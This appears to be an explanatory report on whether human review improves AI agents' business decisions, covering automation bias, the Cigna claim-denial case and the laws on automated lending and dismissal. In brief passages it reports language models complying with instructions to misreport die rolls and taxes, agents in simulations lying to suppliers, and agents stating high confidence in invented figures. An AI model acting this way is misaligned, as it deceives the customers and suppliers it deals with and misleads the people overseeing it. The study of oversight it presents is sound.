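Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In a counterexample she gives, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the manufacturer took the blame, partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the story became public. She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects that other people who had as much control, or more, escaped attention.

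This is an objection to token oversight. A firm can answer it by giving the manager fewer orders to review and the authority to refuse them, or by removing her from the process and making whoever set up the agent responsible for the result. Either is better than keeping her in the process with 72 seconds to review each order.

### Do people cheat more through machines?

People who carry out a decision can refuse to do something dishonest. Automation may weaken this check by making cheating easier to request and by replacing an employee who might have refused.

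*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested both possibilities in 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

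| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Wrote down what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

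In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the three program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. The researchers think that lying feels wrong to people and that vague instructions make it feel less wrong. To cheat with rules, participants must write down that a one should become a six, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit and leave the lie to the program.

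The 15% probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random settings would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. The stakes were also tiny, 60 cents or less. However, anyone who wanted accuracy could easily have chosen the end of the dial labelled for accuracy, and the pattern persisted when the researchers changed the labels. Other studies have linked cheating in the die task to real conduct such as fare-dodging.

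Later experiments used instructions in ordinary language, which is how most people now direct AI agents. By their own account, participants asked for some cheating in about 25% of their instructions, a similar share to that with written rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In one version, participants reported income, and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85% of the income and machines 83%.

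Human and AI agents differed far more in how they responded. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. The most effective remedy was to end each instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting. With a general reminder about honesty instead, every model except GPT-4, the oldest of the four, still complied most of the time in the die task.

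These models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may refuse more often. But some newer agents in Andon Labs' simulations lied to suppliers when their task was simply to make money, which is close to setting the dial fully to profit. A firm that replaces its sales staff with agents may lose people who would have refused to lie. It can recover part of that check by putting explicit prohibitions in writing and making managers specify how the agent should reach its targets.

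*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about a shared danger. The same paper describes an older experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose human agents who would donate the least, so people were delegating selfish acts before AI agents existed. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as generous to someone who had handed a decision to a language model as to someone whose decision the model had taken over by chance. That is reassuring about how people treat those who delegate, but it doesn't show whether delegating makes people less honest.

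### How requiring a person can do wrong

Human decisions have faults too, and these harm the people affected. Some loan officers distrust applicants with foreign names. Two officers may reach opposite conclusions about identical files, and a careful one may take three weeks to answer a baker who needs a loan for a van by Friday. If software would have treated her more fairly and answered sooner, requiring a person to decide wrongs her.

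Matthias describes a system that researchers built to look for lung cancer in microscope images in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert had to confirm each diagnosis, patients there would get no diagnosis at all. Elish is concerned about pilots who take the blame, but she accepts that automation has made flying much safer.

This case depends on the software being better, which varies from task to task. An agent that has learned from a bank's past decisions may have learned its officers' prejudices, and it will apply them to every applicant, while a prejudiced officer affects only the applications he or she handles. However, the bank can rerun 10,000 old applications through the agent with the names changed and measure the difference, which would be hard to do with an officer. Whether human review improves an agent's decisions is also a factual question, and the answer may differ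 between lending and medicine.

### Which decisions does each argument cover?

Hardly any of these arguments apply to a password reset. The harm is small and easy to undo, nobody needs mercy, and there is little to gain from lying. The unnecessary order of heaters is almost as simple morally, because the retailer loses its own money. The retailer may have good commercial reasons to make a person approve a $40,000 order, but the main moral constraint is that it must not blame a manager who had no time to check.

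Choosing a supplier is more serious if the heaters could catch fire. The responsibility gap matters here because people outside the firm could be harmed. The argument supports having a named person who understands the agent, decides what it may buy and accepts responsibility for that choice, but it doesn't require that person to approve every order. Dishonesty is a risk in setting prices, negotiating and filing tax returns, because lying can be profitable. For these tasks, the experiments by Köbis and colleagues support explicit instructions and prohibitions, and perhaps involving a person where lying would be most profitable.

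Lending and hiring involve many decisions about individuals. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system, while the claim to another person's judgement applies most clearly to people the agent turns down. A bank could reasonably let an agent approve loans by itself and give refused applicants quick access to an officer with discretion. Where delay is dangerous, as with a payment that looks like fraud, the agent may have to act before a person hears from those affected.

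Dismissal is the strongest case for having a person decide before the company acts. The harm is serious and hard to reverse, the reasons are personal, and a few days' delay rarely hurts anyone. But the person who decides must be free to disagree with the agent. Otherwise the worker gets no real hearing, and the manager only takes the blame.

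## Does a human reviewer make automated decisions better?

A human reviewer improves automated decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In experiments, many reviewers do not, especially when the AI is better at the task than they are. A worker facing dismissal may have a claim to a human decision even if review doesn't reduce errors, but a firm that pays someone to check orders or invoices mostly wants fewer errors.

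Reviewers make two kinds of mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The heater retailer's purchasing manager would show this bias if she approved the software's order for 2,000 heaters the day after a colleague told her the warehouse was full. The opposite mistake is rejecting good automated advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. She would make this mistake if she cancelled a sensible order because she distrusts software.

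Suppose 1% of an agent's decisions are wrong and a reviewer spots 60% of the wrong ones. If she reviews 10,000 decisions, she corrects 60 errors. But the other 9,900 decisions were right, and if she overturns just 2% of those, she adds 198 new errors. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right decisions that she overturns. In this example, f has to stay below about 0.6%. If the agent were wrong 20% of the time, she could overturn almost 15% of its right decisions and still help. So the better the agent, the harder it is for a reviewer to add anything. (The formula counts all errors equally. A bank may gladly delay ten honest payments to stop one fraud.)

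### Experiments on checking machine advice

The best-known summary of the older evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

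Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, and the combinations did usually beat people working alone. But a firm with a good agent needs to know whether adding a reviewer will improve on the agent alone, and on that question the results are discouraging. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's agents, so the size of the effect may have changed. Its cause probably hasn't, because people still have to work out which advice to ignore.

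How much people over-rely on AI seems to depend on who they are and what they are checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them unfamiliar jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and similar studies that did find it found much weaker evidence. (The survey's subgroups add up to ten studies, so the counts are approximate.)

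Expertise may help, but skilled reviewers can still rely too much on an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes 1999 research by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. A 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool but later drifted back towards their old habits, so a firm that tests its reviewers only in the first month might get a misleading result.

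The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many office systems also make rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it. For example, approving an order takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason and finding another supplier.

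Practice may not help much by itself. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The same article describes successful oversight by child welfare experts, who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and by people in self-driving cars, who intervened when the car was getting into danger. A driver can often see the danger without relying on the car's software, but the purchasing manager has no such view of the warehouse.

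Automation bias is hard to measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. But a reviewer who agrees with an excellent agent 98% of the time may be doing the job perfectly. A firm can tell good judgement from rubber-stamping only by looking at what reviewers do when the agent is wrong.

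### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

Firms often add human review to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests whether this works. The experiment is unusually useful because the reviewers were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany whose pay depended on whom they chose.

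The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and decided how much borrowed money to return, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use either characteristic.

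Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI, and a third saw grades from the generic one, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

| AI support | Professionals | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
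| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this reluctance to follow the AI "algorithm aversion". Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they earned no more with AI than without it. They ignored much of the useful information in the grades, yet the grades still shifted their choices towards men.

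This doesn't show that the generic AI would have been fairer without reviewers. The professionals followed it so loosely that their choices were probably less skewed than its grades. Picking someone to add up numbers is also not much like picking an accountant. The professionals had no interview to read, so they could not use the knowledge of individual circumstances that they considered their main advantage. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who work on recruitment technology, note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring are still scarce.

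Thirteen of the professionals gave follow-up interviews. They said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. A firm can provide guidance and feedback fairly easily, but it is harder to get an employee to challenge a discriminatory recommendation that the employer seems to want.

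### Approval in name only at Cigna

Most of these experiments at least gave people time to think. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and marked the claim for denial if they did not match. A company doctor then signed off a whole batch.

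According to the company documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At three minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours.

A doctor is formally in the loop for every PxDx denial, but if the report is right, the software decides in practice. PxDx is more than a decade old and much simpler than an AI agent, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". But any business could copy the arrangement with an agent.

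One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused. The test had confirmed his deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows how much a reviewer can learn from reading the file, but few patients get such a review. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so unless wrongly refused patients appeal much more often than others, most wrong denials would stand.

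Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit by patients, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, and that doctors approve denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code and the company's coverage policy.

In the lawsuit, Cigna argued that doctors had made the decisions, as its insurance plans promised, because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument, finding that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a related claim under California law, the judge reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on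 a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage of a case, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the system on them, and they offered no evidence in reply. A fourth left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

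As of 24 August 2026, the two sides were still collecting evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients file their main brief for a class action on 29 October and a reply in March 2027. So far, the case supports the narrow point that if a company promises a doctor's decision, a doctor's signature on the software's decision may not be enough.

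### How much can two reviewers check?

Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour days. If the firm has two reviewers, they can check 320 decisions a day, or 3.2% of the total.

If 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, it makes 100 errors a day. Reviewers who pick decisions at random will see about three of these errors. If they catch 60% of those, they catch about two and the other 98 go uncorrected. With 63 reviewers, enough to check every decision, 40 errors a day would still be missed.

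At 1.2 seconds a decision, the same two people could approve all 10,000 in a morning, and the firm's records would show that a person had reviewed every one. A moderate increase in speed is a more realistic temptation. If the reviewers spent 90 seconds on each decision instead of three minutes, they could check 640 instead of 320. But if the share of errors they caught fell from 60% to 30%, they would catch no more errors than before.

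Choosing risky cases helps much more. The reviewers still check 320 decisions, but software picks those most likely to be wrong, such as orders based on a stock figure that disagrees with another record. The last column below assumes that reviewers also overturn 2% of the correct decisions they check.

| Share of checked decisions that are wrong | Errors seen | Errors caught | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
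| 1% (random choice) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 5% | 16 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 16% | 50 | 30 | 5.4 |
| 31% (all 100 errors) | 100 | 60 | 4.4 |

When cases are chosen for review at random, the reviewers add more errors than they catch. If the selection method picks out half the errors, the same two reviewers catch 30 and add about five. The last row shows an upper limit that no real selection method will reach.

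Selecting orders by the size of the possible loss can also make sense. Suppose that five of the 100 daily errors cost $40,000 each and the other 95 cost $100 each, for a total of $209,500. If the 320 largest orders include the five expensive errors and no others, reviewers who check these orders catch three errors on average. That is only slightly more than they would catch by choosing orders at random, but it saves $120,000 instead of about $4,000.

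If software sends reviewers only unusual orders, nobody will see a mistake that looks ordinary. Selecting orders by the agent's own confidence has the same weakness, because the agent may report high confidence in a stock figure it has invented. Random checks can find such mistakes, so the firm can set aside 20 of its 320 daily checks for decisions picked at random. Over 250 working days, those 5,000 checks would include about 50 errors, and the reviewers would catch about 30 of them. That is enough to notice a common type of error that the selection keeps missing, but probably not a rare one.

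Practitioners describe the same shortage of attention. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists, who reported that businesses find it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. In their survey of 370 executives, 80% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools, so they have a commercial interest in that result. Still, an automatic block such as a spending cap applies to all 10,000 decisions without the fatigue that affects a human reviewer.

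### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He starts from evidence that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies offer little protection. But they reassure the public, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to abandon, and blame the algorithms' errors on the staff who operate them. Green wrote about governments, but a business can also point to its reviewers when a customer or regulator complains.

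*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that focusing on the reviewer, even a careful one, may be a mistake, because what matters in a serious decision is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape it. A loan officer might check the baker's application thoroughly without asking her why she closed the bakery.

One reply is that these reviews failed because they were badly designed. The Cigna report doesn't show that doctors can't review claims, since the outside doctor who opened van Terheyden's file disagreed with the software. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no guidance on overriding the AI and no feedback, and both are easy to provide. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, recommends testing oversight before relying on it, and not relying on it if the tests find that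 it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

Green would agree with much of this. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He disagrees mainly about how often better design will be enough.

It may not be enough when the system is profitable because review is weak. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay such claims than to review them. On that account, careful review would have removed much of the reason for having PxDx, however well the doctors were trained. Green's objection is strongest in cases like this and weaker for the heater retailer, which wants its purchasing manager to catch bad orders because it loses its own money on them.

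### What a reviewer needs

In a meaningful review, the reviewer has the information, authority and time to change the outcome. The evidence suggests ways to provide all three, but also that they are not enough.

The reviewer must have some information that did not come from the agent. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the professionals still followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one. If the agent reasons soundly from a wrong stock figure, an explanation of its reasoning is of little use to the purchasing manager. She needs the warehouse's own count on the same screen. It may also help her to write down roughly how many heaters she would order before she sees the agent's proposal. In the two studies reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged AI output that was usually right,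 and it was hard to help them once they had the AI's answer.

A reviewer has time to check only some cases properly. If a proper check takes the manager ten minutes, she can review 48 orders in an eight-hour day, so the retailer has to choose which 48 of its 400 orders she sees. If she had to review all 400, she would have only 72 seconds for each and would again be blamed for errors she had no time to catch.

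Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to have authority over an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, and that doing so does not harm their careers when the firm measures how fast they work. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. A retailer that ranks managers by orders approved per hour would discourage them from checking orders carefully, which is what it pays them to do. Rejecting an order should also take about as little effort as approving it.

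To do the job well, a reviewer with all of this also has to know enough about buying heaters to recognise a bad order, and to keep that knowledge while an agent does most of the buying. She needs guidance on which reasons justify an override, and regular feedback on how her past decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Without it, a manager who cancels good orders out of suspicion may never learn that they were good.

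The retailer can then measure whether review works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training reviewers on cases that are known to be wrong. The retailer could also mix orders it knows are wrong into the manager's normal work, and block them from reaching suppliers. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A colleague can recheck a sample of the orders she rejects to estimate how many were fine. With these two numbers and the agent's error rate, the retailer can tell whether she is reducing errors or adding to them. If she still catches only 20 of the 100 after getting better information and more time, the retailer should stop treating her approval as a safeguard and lower the amount the agent can spend.

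## Which business decisions does the law reserve for people?

The law reserves few business decisions for people, and nearly all of them are decisions about individuals. A retailer in Paris, London or San Francisco can let an agent order $40,000 of heaters by itself, but it may face limits if the agent also refuses customers credit or dismisses staff. Some laws ban decisions that software makes alone. Others let the person affected ask for human review, or require only that someone oversee the system. The table shows how each law applies when an agent decides without a person, as of December 2026.

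| Decision | European Union | Britain | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, with human review on request | Opt-out or human appeal from January 2027, with wide exemptions | Human review on request from January 2027, where commercially reasonable |
| Dismissing an employee | Banned, with exceptions that rarely fit | Allowed under data law, with human review on request | Banned from July 2027 | As for loans |
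| Closing a gig worker's account | A person must decide, under national laws due by 2 December 2026 | As for dismissal | Opt-out or human appeal at larger firms from January 2027 | Not covered if the worker is a contractor |
| Refusing health cover on medical grounds | Banned, with narrow exceptions for health data | Banned, with narrow exceptions for health data | A licensed clinician must decide | Health insurers are exempt |

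### Refusing a loan in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this as a ban that applies even if no one objects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, also describes it as a general ban with exceptions.

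Suppose that the baker whose bank refused her $15,000 for a van lives in Vienna. Article 22 covers the refusal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision about a person. The baker trades under her own name, so she qualifies. If a limited company owned the bakery and applied for the loan, Article 22 would not normally help her.
- It rests solely on automated processing. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities discount a reviewer who lacks the authority and competence to change the result, so an officer who always clicks "confirm" makes no difference.
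- It has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the refusal. It can base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

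The contract exception is the most disputed. Under the authorities' guidelines, receiving thousands of applications a day does not make automation necessary for a bank if a less intrusive method would work as well. If the bank does satisfy an exception, it may automate the decision, but the people it turns down have a right to human review.

The EU's revised consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, add a similar right to human intervention for household borrowers. They don't cover the baker, because a delivery van is a business purchase.

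### Two rulings on credit scores

Banks often buy a credit score from another company, which makes it harder to say who decided whether to lend. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If Article 22 covered only the bank's final step, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank could have claimed that the officer who signed had made it.

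The ruling matters beyond credit, for example in hiring. A company that sells software to rank job applicants could be making the decisions itself if employers nearly always follow the ranking. It is still unclear how closely they would have to follow the ranking for this to apply, since the Court set no percentage, but an employer that rejects the software's first choice half the time probably doesn't draw strongly on it.

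In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

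This ruling makes it more useful to ask for a human reviewer, though it does not itself require a person to take part in the decision. If the baker learns that she would have got the loan without the four-month gap in her income, she knows to tell the reviewer about her father.

### Proposed changes in Brussels and a new rule in Britain

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of a "digital omnibus" that would amend several laws at once. The draft would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. That would settle the argument about the contract exception largely in the bank's favour. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

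National governments seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22. In February 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), this draft appears to drop the changes. Neither the revised draft nor the earlier one is law, so the original article still applies.

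Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets a company automate most significant decisions if it provides safeguards. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data.

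If the baker lived in Leeds, her bank would no longer need to show that automation was necessary or that she had consented, but she could still ask for a person to review a refusal. The change therefore matters more to people who never ask for a review than to those who do. An EU regulator can object to the automation itself, while a British regulator would usually have to find a fault in the safeguards.

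Under the Act, a decision is solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define this phrase further by regulation.

### Loans in the United States

American federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal rule requires a person to make the decision. California and Colorado have each written broader rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027.

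California's regulations cover systems that replace human decision-making in areas including lending, housing, employment and health care. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person who can overturn it. The rules don't apply to a business whose own reviewers know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

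This gives firms a reason to provide real review, because having a clerk who only clicks "confirm" doesn't qualify them for the exemption. But many firms are exempt anyway, because the regulations apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. California's privacy law also excludes data covered by federal financial privacy law, so much of consumer lending is exempt.

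Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its narrower replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, was adopted in May 2026 and has no size threshold. When an automated system has materially influenced a decision that goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also offer "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses 50,000 people a month may well argue that reviewing every refusal would be unreasonable.

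The legal definition of the review requires a reviewer with training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's recommendation. In the baker's case, that evidence would presumably include her accounts since the bakery reopened. Draft rules of 6 October 2026 would require the business to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The review could therefore come too late for a bakery that needs a van by Friday.

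Unlike California, Colorado applies its law even when a person reviews every output. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the law has no general exception for human review. A firm therefore cannot avoid the disclosures with a token signature if the output affects the result.

Enforcement in Colorado is uncertain because Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in federal court. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general will not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or in the two weeks after that ruling. Jones Walker reported on 26 October that xAI's deadline to file the request had not started to run, because the rules were not final. A Colorado lender that ignores a request for review on 2 January 2027 may therefore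 face no action from the attorney general, although people can still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, but not to approve each decision. High-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness, hiring and dismissing workers, and pricing life and health insurance.

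Article 14 covers the design of the system, which is mainly the developer's job. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 covers deployers, such as banks. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell the people affected that the system is in use, and employers must tell their workers.

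Under these articles, a bank could have a human-on-the-loop arrangement with one trained officer in charge of an agent that refuses 1,000 applicants a day. The articles set no minimum for the number of officers or the time spent on each case.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a second omnibus, separate from the GDPR proposal. Digital Policy Alert records a provisional deal on 7 May and the European Parliament's vote on 16 June. National governments confirmed the agreed text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The amendments entered into force in July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval,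 such as lifts.

Article 22 remains in force during the postponement. Until December 2027, the bank in Vienna may have no duty under the AI Act to train an overseer, but it still cannot refuse the baker automatically unless an exception applies.

### Dismissing an employee

Article 22 also covers dismissal, and its exceptions are hard to apply to it. An employer will struggle to show that software must make the decision alone, because managers have always made it. Consent is also a weak basis, because an employee who fears losing the job can hardly refuse.

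California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the evidence does not support the output, the employer may not use the output.

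The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. On request, the employer must describe the worker's data that the system used.

The law is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law doesn't stop employers from rejecting applicants using software alone, though other rules may apply. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

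The law doesn't define "primarily", and that could matter a lot. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, people will probably test this gap in court. Suppose software lists the ten least productive workers in a warehouse of 200, and a manager picks three of them to dismiss. Because the software had already excluded the other 190, it's unclear whether the decision was primarily hers or the software's.

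The law also seems to let a reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. If the system decided to dismiss an employee because a faulty door sensor recorded them as late, the reviewer could confirm the dismissal by checking that sensor's log. Reviewers need information that did not come from the system, which the law allows but does not require.

### One dismissal in three cities

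Suppose a retail chain with $60 million in annual revenue uses an agent to manage attendance. On 15 December 2026, the agent counts nine missed shifts by a shop assistant and emails her a dismissal notice. No manager sees it. She has worked there for three years, and she missed the shifts because she was on protected leave to care for her mother. The leave was in her personnel file, which the agent did not read. (National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* uses a similar case to explain the new law.)

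In Paris, the dismissal almost certainly breaks Article 22. It is solely automated, it ends her contract, and none of the exceptions plausibly applies. French employment law also requires the employer to invite her to a meeting at least five working days ahead, explain its reasons there and listen to her reply. She would have mentioned the leave at that meeting. The employer must then wait at least two more working days before sending the dismissal letter. She can complain to the data protection authority and seek compensation from an employment tribunal.

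In London, data protection law may permit the automated dismissal if the chain tells her how to challenge it and lets her reach a person who can reverse it. If the agent had used her medical information, the stricter rule on sensitive data would apply. Her stronger claim is for unfair dismissal, because a tribunal would ask whether the employer acted reasonably, and dismissing her by email without a hearing almost certainly fails that test. She can bring this claim because she has worked there for more than the required two years, a period that falls to six months on 1 January 2027. A worker dismissed after three months would have the same data safeguards but usually couldn't claim unfair dismissal.

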